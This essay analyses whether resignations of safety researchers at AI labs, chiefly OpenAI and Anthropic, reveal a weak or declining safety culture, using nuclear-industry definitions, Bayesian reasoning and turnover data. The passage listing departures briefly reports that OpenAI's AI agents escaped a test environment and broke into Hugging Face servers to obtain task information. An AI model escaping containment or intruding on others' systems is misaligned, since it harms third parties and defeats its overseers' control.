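# What a pattern of resignations can reveal about an AI lab's safety culture

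## What safety culture is, and the departures in question

AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable AI models, employ researchers to work on safety. These researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make models behave as their makers intend, and write the safety reports that labs publish when they release models. Many have left since 2020, and some publicly criticised their employer as they did. Outsiders often take a run of such departures as a sign that the lab has stopped caring about safety. They may be right, but the conclusion needs an argument, because people leave jobs for many reasons and outsiders can't see how a lab's staff handle safety problems day to day.

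David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years at the company, where he had led the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI companies were not careful enough and that their culture was at fault. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his statement that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". The company responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

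Robinson's essay gives readers some reason to change their minds about OpenAI, because he saw the release process from the inside a dozen times. But he is one person, he might have moved on after three and a half years anyway, and his idea of enough care may be stricter than that of the colleagues who stayed. What he complained about is also hard to define. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants, and the idea of a safety culture comes from the nuclear industry.

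### The nuclear origin of the term

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Later that year the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its summary report on the accident review. The group expanded on the idea in a 1988 report on basic safety principles (IAEA, 1998). The phrase spread before people agreed on what it meant. The group returned to the subject in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), cited as INSAG-4. In the foreword, the agency's Director General admitted that the meaning was still open to interpretation and that the industry lacked guidance on how to assess safety culture.

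INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". The panel intended this to cover both attitudes and structures, so a plant falls short if its engineers are conscientious but nobody has the authority to act on their worries, or if it is well organised but its staff don't care. The last phrase ties the right amount of attention to the size of the hazard, so a level of care that suits one hazard can be too low for a bigger one.

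Most of the panel's concrete advice is about ordinary good management: clear lines of authority, defined duties, training, documentation, audits and reviews. The panel also wants operators to learn from mistakes and to avoid discipline that would lead staff to hide them. But "overriding" implies a conflict, and a few passages discuss what should happen when safety gets in the way of output. A good operator's policy states that safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict. The operator employs enough experienced people to do safety work without undue haste, and it does not base bonuses on output alone. In one of the panel's examples, a plant's restart is running late for safety reasons and the staff are worried about the delay. What managers tell the staff at that point shows which goal comes first.

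Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. To an outsider, a careful lab and a careless one will look much the same when tests come back clean and the launch is months away. Their differences show when a tester asks for two more weeks just days before a launch.

That wording is more neutral than the panel's. INSAG-4 treats safety culture as an achievement, since its definition already includes the good result. Other bodies use the term for whatever habits an organisation has. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail industry's safety body RSSB, notes that no universal definition exists and lists several competing ones, including a British employers' federation's from 1990, "the way we do things around here". In the neutral sense, every lab has a safety culture, and one can ask how strong it is.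 The panel itself uses this sense when it writes about judging how effective a safety culture is.

The panel's main difficulty was judging safety culture, because attitudes are intangible. It concluded that attitudes leave tangible traces, from which an inspector can infer them. It expected every manager who read its list of virtues to reply "But this is what we do already", so it went into detail. At a plant, an inspector can look at the number and severity of significant events, the backlog of work orders, how long safety systems have been out of service, and how thoroughly the operator reviews what went wrong. Outsiders see little of this kind of record from an AI lab, but they do see resignations, at least the publicized ones, so they use them as a substitute for the evidence an inspector would prefer.

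The nuclear comparison is limited because plant operators can follow procedures that engineers have good reason to trust, while AI researchers have no equivalent yet for the hardest part of their problem. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that they still have no reliable way to align AI systems, meaning to make them pursue what people intend. Nolan (2026) reported his statement in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. So a lab with an excellent safety culture could still cause a disaster, and one with a poor safety culture could avoid disaster for years by luck. The panel expected a plant's safety record to reflect its culture only "in the long term", and AI labs do not yet have a long-term record.

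### Climate, policy and strategy

Three neighbouring things are easy to confuse with safety culture.

Safety climate is what staff say, usually in a survey, about how much safety counts where they work. INSAG-4 does not rely on surveys, but it similarly recommends talking to staff at various levels to find out whether they follow procedures when a quicker method is available, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and whether managers and peers respect a good safety attitude. The answers are evidence about the culture, but they can mislead. Staff may sincerely report that safety comes first at a company that has never yet had to give anything up for it. They may also have grown so used to a shortcut that they no longer see it as one. A resignation letter carries some of the same information as a survey answer, but a survey goes to everybody, while the letter comes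 from somebody who chose to write it.

Written policy is what the organisation has promised to do. OpenAI's main document of this kind is its Preparedness Framework, which covers how the company assesses and handles severe risks from its models. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that Robinson led the drafting of the current version. Even so, he blames the culture and not a missing rule. The nuclear panel called a company's policy statement the primary indication of commitment at the top, but it also warned that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically".

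The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein illustrated the gap between professed values and conduct in a draft for an IAEA meeting (Schein 2014). Doctors were not washing their hands often enough, and a series of rules and persuasion programmes had failed to change that. When somebody sincerely asked groups of doctors why, they said that washing was inconvenient and took time. One result was the hand-washing dispensers now found throughout hospitals. The rule was clear, so anyone who studied only the rule would have thought the hospital had no problem. Schein's general advice, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, is to look for places where conduct conflicts with professed values and then find out what drives the conduct. For an AI lab, this suggests that a broken commitment is a better clue to the culture than the commitment's wording, and that a new, stricter policy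 shows little until the lab has given something up to follow it.

Strategy is the choice of what to build. For an AI lab, that means whether to develop frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) at all, and how fast. A researcher who thinks no lab should be doing this can resign from one whose daily safety work is first-rate, just as someone who thinks nuclear power is a mistake can still agree that a particular plant is well run. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, complained about both culture and strategy in a single post. By Nolan's account, he faulted OpenAI, where he had worked before, for staff who had not taken in the stakes, which is a point about culture. He faulted Anthropic for racing even though its staff understood the risks, which is a point about strategy. A letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to slow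 automated AI development, also belongs mostly under strategy. It is evidence that many insiders worry about the pace of the whole industry, but much weaker evidence about how any one employer treats a safety test.

Strategy does affect safety culture, because a lab that has decided to race will find it harder to give its safety staff the unhurried working conditions that the nuclear panel asked for. Still, many resignations over strategy would have happened at a well-run lab too, so not all of them are evidence about safety culture.

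### Weak culture and declining culture

A lab's safety culture is weak if it gives safety too little weight now, and declining if it gives safety less weight than it used to. A lab can have either problem without the other, because it may always have been careless, or it may have slipped from excellent to good. A single assessment of the present can support a claim that the culture is weak, but a claim that it is declining needs at least two assessments, made at different dates by comparable methods.

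People leaving AI labs have claimed both that safety culture declined and that it was poor, and reports of their resignations tend to conflate the two claims. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he described a decline, writing that over the past years safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Coxon's remark about OpenAI's staff describes a state without comparing it to a better past.

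Robinson's complaint does not fit either category very well. As The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge, an approach known as "iterative deployment". He argues that failures under this approach do more damage as the models grow more capable. On that account, the hazard grew while the company's habits may not have changed at all. The 1991 definition covers this case because it measures attention against significance, so a culture can become inadequate without changing. Looking for decline would also be the wrong way to test Robinson's claim, since going back to the OpenAI of 2022 would not satisfy him.

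Good comparisons over time are scarce. One of the few public numbers comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. He told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, only about 16 remained by August 2024. This figure does compare two points in time, but it is one former employee's estimate, and it counts staff without measuring their habits. Kokotajlo added that some of those who remained had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record on safety.

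People who join a lab because of its reputation for care will notice when that care slips and may leave, while people who join a lab that never had such a reputation have less to be disappointed by. If that is right, departures may depend more on whether a lab's safety culture has changed than on how good it is, and a lab with a poor but steady culture could lose hardly anyone over safety. This is a plausible guess about motives, and it is a reason not to rank labs by counting their resignations.

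### The departures, 2020 to October 2026

- In 2020 and 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic, among them the engineer Ben Mann, whom Fletcher and Khan (2026) mention in *Pathways to AGI*.
- In May 2024 Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned as joint heads of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team, as Goldman reported.
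- In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for human-level AI, left the company, according to Gizmodo.
- In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026).
- The same month Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, resigned as well, according to Future Humanism's *The People Who Built AI Safety Are Walking Away* (2026), and Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, covered that month's resignations at the two labs together.
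- In July 2026 news broke that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under one executive, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.
- In the second week of September 2026 Coxon, whose research was on how to train models, announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic.
- At the start of October 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what the company later called a "breach of trust", a charge they dispute, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
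- On 3 October 2026 Robinson's essay appeared, about a week after he had left OpenAI, by the company's account in 第一财经's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026).

The October departures followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A large group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August, ABC News reported.

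## How departures can count as evidence

In May 2024, a week after Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI, Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the "best explanation" for their departures was that the company had stopped taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. He had other evidence besides the two resignations. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power and then dissolved the team within a year. Two members of OpenAI's governance team, Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, had also quit. In November 2023, the board members most concerned with safety had tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had lost their own seats instead.

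Salib's main argument is that the researchers who left gave up a lot. For a researcher who believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, he wrote, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on the problem, with the best systems to study and plenty of money. Giving that up is a costly signal, an act that is hard to fake because the person loses something by doing it. Salib argued against the explanation that the safety team had become obsolete and its heads were trying to stay relevant, since both men could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. He allowed that people inside OpenAI might reasonably have come to disagree about how large the risk was, but argued that it was still reckless to disband the team less than a year after setting it up.

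Salib is right to compare explanations, but his list of alternatives is short, and he did not consider that the leavers might do the same work elsewhere. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Leike joined Anthropic later that year, and Sutskever started his own lab, SSI. A researcher who can continue the work at another well-equipped lab gives up much less by leaving. The move then shows that the researcher preferred the new employer, which is weaker than showing that the old one had abandoned safety.

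### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the inference from departures to a declining safety culture has four premises:

1. More safety staff left than ordinary turnover would predict.
2. They left because of safety.
3. Their complaint was about safety culture, and not about strategy or something personal.
4. Their judgement of the culture was accurate.

The number of resignations is weak evidence for outsiders, because they usually don't know how many safety staff leave a lab in a normal year. Growth makes raw counts even harder to interpret. If the same share of staff leaves every year, a lab that doubles in size will have twice as many resignations. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data firm Zeki showing that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022.

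Motives are hard to establish because many leavers don't give one, and those who do are not a random sample. According to Goldman, Kokotajlo could not speak to the reasons behind all the OpenAI resignations. He suspected that his former colleagues shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work) and was not ready for it. His suspicion is some evidence because he knew these people, but it is one person's guess about the motives of a dozen others.

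Someone who leaves a lab and talks about danger may not be talking about its safety culture. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarised New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside a company. Only some of these reasons bear on how a lab treats a safety test. Press reports can blur the difference. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, wrote that Coxon had attacked Anthropic's safety practices, although his main complaint about the company was its strategy.

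An employee who resigns can also be sincere but wrong. Researchers may see little of a lab's work beyond their own team. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former OpenAI employee said they could never tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. This is a criticism of OpenAI, but it also raises doubts about how much any one employee knew. Judging whether a lab pays enough attention to danger also requires judging how serious the danger is. Goldman pointed out that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in the field, thought in 2024 that the safety community's fears were overblown. Someone who agreed with them could accept every fact in Leike's statement and still find OpenAI's safety culture adequate.

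A departing employee's concerns are more credible when colleagues who stay share them, because those colleagues have no resignation to justify. Several of Coxon's colleagues who were still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns, according to Curi. But they were reacting to his post, so their support is not entirely independent evidence.

A reader who is 80% sure of each of the argument's four premises, assuming that the ones before it hold, should be only 41% sure of all four together (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The culture may still be declining even if the argument fails, so the remaining 59% is not the probability that the culture is fine. One leaver with dates, documents and a specific broken promise can support a conclusion about safety culture even at a lab with normal turnover. An unusual number of departures adds a reason to think that the problem went beyond one person's disappointment.

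### What else could explain a run of departures

Any large employer will now and then have an unusual number of resignations in one month by chance alone. People get tired, their shares vest, or their partners find work in another city.

Rivals also recruit AI researchers aggressively. Curi wrote that competition in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI offered some staff bonuses of more than $2 million, plus extra equity worth $20 million or more, to stop them from joining SSI, according to Reuters reporting that Nolan cites. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, hired 20 people from OpenAI for her start-up before announcing it. In June 2026 DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within days of each other. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*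 (2026) presented these departures as part of the competition for talent.

For comparison, current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan attributed the lab's wave of famous departures to cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in rivals that had yet to go public. Zeki's analysts suspected that stricter rules on publishing research also played a part. None of these reasons is about safety. A lab can therefore lose many of its best people in a short time without any dispute over safety, and an outsider who saw only the list of names could not tell whether there had been one.

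The case of John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led its alignment work, shows how hard it is to classify individual departures. Goldman lists him among the departures from OpenAI's AGI-safety staff. Obsolete reported that he went to Anthropic in August 2024 and had left for Murati's company by the following February. If his first move counts against OpenAI's safety culture, his second should count against Anthropic's. Neither move is much evidence about safety unless we know why he made it.

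When two groups fight over who decides, members of the losing group may leave, and their departures can look like a protest too. Salib considered this reading of the November 2023 boardroom fight and thought that the resignations of 2024 made it harder to believe. But resignations by the losing side are also what we would expect after a power struggle. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the removal of the safety-focused board members had "sealed the deal" for him, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, seemed to have been consolidating power. The factions disagreed about safety, so it is hard to separate a factional departure from a protest over safety. An outsider would want to know whether testing and release decisions got worse after the losing side left.

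By the autumn of 2026 safety-minded researchers seemed to be winning some of these fights. Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI towards working with lawmakers on regulation, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. People with such influence may resign during an argument they are partly winning. Their pay also matters for Salib's argument about cost, because quitting is a smaller sacrifice for someone who has already made a fortune.

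Some who leave think that no company should be building such systems yet. When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. That judgement applies equally to every lab, so it doesn't help identify one whose culture is declining. He also complained about limits on what he could publish, and that complaint was about OpenAI in particular. Coxon's case is similar. According to 不懂经, he was frightened by how capable the next models were likely to be.

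Barrett reported that safety researchers resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week in February 2026. Coincidence or a shared cause, such as the pace of the technology or the state of the job market, would explain the timing more simply than a simultaneous decline in both labs' safety cultures.

These explanations can all be true at once, even at a lab whose safety culture is declining. Suppose a lab starts to overrule its testers, who then become more willing to answer recruiters and leave when they get an offer. Both safety and money contributed to their leaving. How strongly the departures indicate a declining culture depends on how much more likely they were if the culture was declining than if it was not.

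### Putting numbers on it

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if another is true. Suppose that in a given year 40% of labs with a declining safety culture would have a cluster of safety resignations, compared with 10% of other labs. The ratio is 4. If clusters were equally common at both kinds of lab, the ratio would be 1, and a cluster would not help distinguish between them, however dramatic the resignation letters were.

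Bayes' rule gives the effect on a belief. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A reader might start with odds of 1:3, a probability of 25%, that a lab's safety culture is declining. The cluster of resignations multiplies those odds by 4 to give 4:3, a probability of 4 out of 7, or 57%. The reader now thinks a decline is slightly more likely than not. All these numbers are invented for illustration, but that result seems about right for a single cluster with no further details.

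The 10% includes every way in which a lab with a sound culture can lose people. Suppose rivals are recruiting aggressively that year, and that this raises the chance of a cluster at a sound lab from 10% to 30%. It would also raise the chance at a declining lab, say from 40% to 55%. The ratio drops to 55/30, or about 1.8, and the reader ends up with a 38% probability that the lab is declining instead of 57%. Because the job market can change how much the same resignations reveal, a reader should find out about it before drawing conclusions about the lab.

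A much bigger error comes from counting one event several times. Suppose five researchers resign within a few weeks, and the reader gives each resignation its own ratio of 4. The five ratios multiply to 1,024, the odds become 1,024:3, and the reader is 99.7% certain. This multiplication is valid only if, for a lab in a given state, one resignation doesn't make the next more likely. Among five people who shared a manager and perhaps a future employer, it surely does. The correct ratio for each later resignation takes the earlier ones as already known, and it may be barely above 1. If the departures are so closely linked that the first has a ratio of 4 and each of the other four has a ratio of only 1.1, the total is 5.9 and the probability is 66%.

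The combined likelihood ratio for five resignations should be closer to the product of their individual ratios if the people who left came from different teams, went to different places and each described a different incident.

### Why departures cluster

Departures cluster even in workplaces where nobody alleges a scandal. Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Turnover Contagion* (2009), proposed that people decide whether to leave partly by watching their colleagues. Changing jobs is risky and hard to judge in advance, so seeing a colleague rewrite a CV or go to an interview can make leaving look like a real option. The researchers tested this at an American hospitality company, with 8,663 staff in about a thousand departments, and at a Midwestern bank, with 234 staff in 45 branches. They surveyed how attached people were to their jobs, meaning how well they fitted in, how many ties they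 had and how much they would lose by leaving. They then tracked who quit over the next 18 months at the hospitality company and two years at the bank.

Coworkers' attachment predicted whether a person would quit, even after Felps and colleagues controlled for that person's own attachment, satisfaction and commitment. When coworkers were one standard deviation more attached than average, the yearly chance of quitting fell from 15.4% to 8.5% at the hospitality company and from 12.9% to 4.2% at the bank. The researchers also asked about job hunting at the bank, where coworkers' job hunting seemed to explain much of the effect. They acknowledged that their evidence of contagion was indirect, because they had not recorded what anyone saw or heard a coworker do. A branch with a terrible manager would also be full of people who feel unattached, look for work and leave, even if none of them imitated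 each other.

Sajjadiani, Kammeyer-Mueller and Benson could better establish the order of events because they tracked departures over time at 1,620 shops. After a high performer quit, turnover among the other high performers was 6% higher in each of the next three months, while turnover among low performers fell. The effect spread between similar people, as specialists in a small AI safety group are. Layoffs set off the most departures. That may matter for OpenAI, which broke up the Superalignment team just as its leaders left, although researchers can transfer to another team, which makes their position rather different from that of shop staff who lose a colleague to a layoff. Sajjadiani and colleagues also point out that people who leave sometimes invite former colleagues to follow them.

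*How Substitutable Are Workers?* uses 34,000 unexpected deaths of employees in Germany to study what happens when a workplace loses someone for reasons unrelated to the job. On average, the remaining workers' wages rose and they became more likely to stay, so losing a colleague does not by itself drive others away. If departures spread, either the first person's choice to leave prompted others to do the same, or whatever pushed that person out is pushing them too. Later departures that merely imitate the first provide almost no new evidence about the lab, but a shared cause could be its safety culture.

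Imitation alone may have only a fairly weak effect on departures. *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (AlKetbi, Yam and colleagues, 2025) used Hong Kong's public register of licensed finance staff, which covers 121,883 people. A person was 23% more likely to leave once more than 30% of their peers had left within six months. About 2.3% of staff leave in a typical month, so this corresponds to a monthly chance of roughly 2.8%. The paper defined peers as people employed at the same firm, so the effect might be stronger in a close-knit team.

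Kokotajlo told Goldman that the exodus from OpenAI was not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". His account is evidence against a planned walkout, but it doesn't show that the departures were independent, because the people who left all worked for the same company and could have noticed one another giving up.

### What is known about turnover at the labs

Published figures on how long lab staff stay come from firms that track careers through online sources. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), from the venture capital firm SignalFire, gives the share of employees still at a company at the end of their second year. Zeki counts how many research and engineering staff a company hires for each one who leaves.

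| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Yearly loss this implies | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

By SignalFire's measure, OpenAI loses staff faster than Anthropic but at about the same rate as Meta, so its overall turnover looks normal for a large technology company. DeepMind ranks second on one measure and last on the other, partly because the measures cover different periods. SignalFire looked at 2023 and 2024, while DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 by the summer of 2026.

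A ratio of hires to departures mixes growth with attrition. A lab that loses 15 of its 100 staff in a year and replaces them has a ratio of 1. A lab that loses 15 of 100 and doubles in size has hired 115 people, for a ratio of nearly 8, though its staff left at the same rate. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year, and with 22 hires per departure that implies yearly departures equal to about 7% of the staff it had at the start of the year. For OpenAI, growth of 97% and a ratio of 5.7 imply about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025. They still favor Anthropic, but the gap in departure rates is a factor of about three, compared with about four for the hiring ratios.

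Neither source has much information about safety teams. SignalFire counts recruiters and salespeople along with researchers, and its figure for Meta covers the whole company, not just its AI staff. It relies on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. AlKetbi and colleagues avoided LinkedIn for that reason. Users often update their profiles months late, to hide a dismissal or to see whether a new job works out, so people who left recently can look like current staff. SignalFire also invests in AI start-ups, so it is not disinterested. Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so it probably misses people like Leike, whose resignations attract the most attention.

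The choice of base rate matters. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. If that is a yearly figure, 83% of them would still be there after two years, compared with 64% at Meta in the 2025 report. Both could be correct, since engineers leave less often than other staff and the 2025 figure covers only people's first two years, when people tend to be more willing to leave. But one could argue for using either figure as the base rate for safety researchers.

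Even a crude base rate is better than none. Nolan describes heavy losses from the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Of the 29 authors named on its 2021 paper, 13 have left. But if DeepMind's staff leave at the rate SignalFire found, about 13 of any 29 would be gone after five years.

### Kokotajlo's thirty

A similar check can be made on OpenAI's AGI-safety staff. In late August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of some 30 remained. He was describing an exodus "in 2024", so about 14 people had left in roughly eight months.

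If OpenAI's 67% two-year retention rate applied to these 30 people, and their chance of leaving were the same every month, we would expect about 3.7 of them to leave within eight months. Eight months is a third of two years, so each person's chance of staying that long is the cube root of 0.67, or 87.5%, and their chance of leaving is 12.5%.

If the 30 people decide independently, the chance of 14 or more departures is about 1 in 220,000, which would all but rule out ordinary turnover. But people in one small field at one company are unlikely to decide independently. A beta-binomial model drops that assumption by letting the chance of leaving differ from group to group. Its correlation ranges from 0, where members of a group decide independently, to 1, where they all stay or all leave. At a correlation of 0.2, which is strong clustering, nearly a third of such groups would lose nobody in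 eight months, and about 1 in 18 would lose 14 or more.

The result also depends on other choices:

| Assumption | Departures expected | Chance of this many or more, if independent | The same, with correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 30 left in eight months | 3.7 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 18 |
| The period was nine months | 4.2 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 15 |
| Only 12 of 30 had left | 3.7 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 12 |
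| Base rate from Hong Kong finance (2.3% a month) | 5.1 | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 11 |
| A wider group, in which 21 of 90 left | 11.2 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 5 |

The last row shows the effect of counting more people as safety staff. Goldman noted that OpenAI had other people working on the safety of its current models. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 60 of them and 7 left, about what the base rate predicts. When they are added to Kokotajlo's group, the total number of departures goes from extremely unlikely to occur by chance to merely unusual. The wider group might be the right one for judging the company as a whole, and the narrower one for judging its preparation for AGI. An analyst who chooses between them after seeing the results can get almost any answer.

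The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and it may favour OpenAI. Imitation as strong as that seen in Hong Kong would raise the expected departures only from 3.7 to about 4.5, far short of 14. Clustering as strong as the model assumes requires the members of a group to share causes, such as a reorganisation or a rival that wants the whole team. A declining safety culture would also be a shared cause, so if part of the 0.2 comes from declining cultures at other companies, the model already treats as ordinary some of what it should be testing for.

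The 1 in 18 figure is the chance of such losses if OpenAI's turnover was ordinary, not the probability that its turnover was ordinary. A likelihood ratio also requires the chance of such losses at a lab whose safety culture is declining. If that chance is one half, the ratio is about 9, which raises prior odds of 1:3 that the culture was declining to 3:1, or 75%. Treating the departures as independent would give a ratio of more than 100,000. Even 9 is probably too high, because Kokotajlo's group came to public notice when it was shrinking. Across several teams at each of a few labs over several years, at least one team was likely to suffer a 1-in-18 loss by chance, and reporters would write about that team rather than the others.

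These calculations don't settle whether OpenAI's attrition was abnormal, because they rely on one former employee's round numbers and a retention rate that covers every kind of staff. An exact headcount would help, but the most useful missing fact is how often teams of that size lose half their members for ordinary reasons.

### Leaving the work without leaving the company

All these counts include only people who quit the company, not those who moved to other teams. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from leading its Preparedness team, which was responsible for tracking catastrophic risks from the company's models, to working on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team that month, then announced on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. As Obsolete reported, OpenAI announced neither change publicly at the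 time.

Within a year, two people stopped leading OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk, but a count of resignations would miss both because neither resigned. Lost authority is even harder to measure. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If that is true, moving him may have mattered more than several resignations by junior researchers.

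Role changes can also make a problem look bigger than it is. After OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, a count of its members would have shown a loss of 100%, although some of them had only changed teams. Candela gave an innocent reason for his move, saying that he had drifted into management years earlier and wanted to build things again. A spokesperson said that he would probably stay involved in preparedness in some way. The motives behind reassignments are as open to doubt as those behind resignations, and a company can reassign people who didn't choose to move.

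Conversely, a strict count of safety staff would leave out Coxon. He is among the best-known people to have left an AI lab over its dangers, but his job was to make models more capable.

A fairer count would start from a list of the company's safety staff on a fixed date, drawn up before anyone knew who would leave. A year or two later, it would record whether each person was still at the company, whether they still worked on safety, and whether they had more or less say over releases than before.

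## Who leaves, and which leavers speak

Outsiders have no such list. They have the names that reach the news, and a name gets there only if a lab hired the person to work on safety, the person left, the person criticised the lab in public, and a reporter took it up. The number of critics the public hears about is therefore a product:

reported critics = safety staff × share who leave × share of leavers who speak × share of speakers whom the press covers

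If the number of reported critics doubles, any of the four factors could be responsible.

Suppose Lab A has 100 people working on safety and Lab B has five. In a year, 10% of Lab A's safety staff and 40% of Lab B's leave, and at both labs a fifth of the leavers publicly criticise their old employer. Lab C has never hired anyone to work on safety.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 5 | 0 |
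| Leavers in a year | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Public critics | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Public critics per 100 safety staff | 2 | 8 | undefined |

A safety researcher is four times as likely to leave Lab B as Lab A, yet Lab A produces five times as many public critics. If people decide independently, the chance of a year without a public critic is 66% at Lab B and 13% at Lab A. A newspaper reader who judged the three labs by their resignations would rank Lab C best and Lab A worst. Dividing resignations by the number of safety staff puts A and B in the right order, but outsiders seldom know that number, and the division can't be done for Lab C, which has no safety staff and so no safety resignations.

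The factors also affect one another. Someone who leaves over safety is more likely to talk about safety afterwards than someone who leaves for better pay. Suppose three of Lab A's ten leavers left over safety, and both of its critics are among those three. Outsiders would then know the motives of only two leavers, both of whom left over safety, although safety motivated only 30% of the departures.

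### What staff expected to find

A lab's reputation affects who applies. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Miles Brundage wrote in 2019 that he was attracted to OpenAI partly because it was a non-profit. The company was then setting up a for-profit arm, which worried him at first, but he came to accept it. He resigned soon after reports that OpenAI planned to restructure as a for-profit company. The newsletter's author suspects a connection, although Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. If the restructuring did matter to him, it was because he had joined a non-profit.

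Safety resignations track the gap between how safe staff expected a lab to be and how safe they found it. A lab that scores 7 out of 10 for safety may therefore lose people who expected a 9, while a lab that scores 3 keeps those who expected a 3.

The gap can widen because the lab gets worse, because recruiters oversold it, or because staff raise their standards as they see what the next models can do. Overselling should mostly drive out recent hires, since they find out soon after joining. Brundage had been at OpenAI for six years. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who resigned weeks after him, had been there for almost three and a half, Futurism reported. A change in the company or in their standards explains departures after that long better than overselling does.

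The gap can also close without the lab improving, if staff get used to lower standards or the lab starts hiring people who expect less. A lab that declines slowly enough could go from a 9 to a 3 over several years with almost no resignations.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

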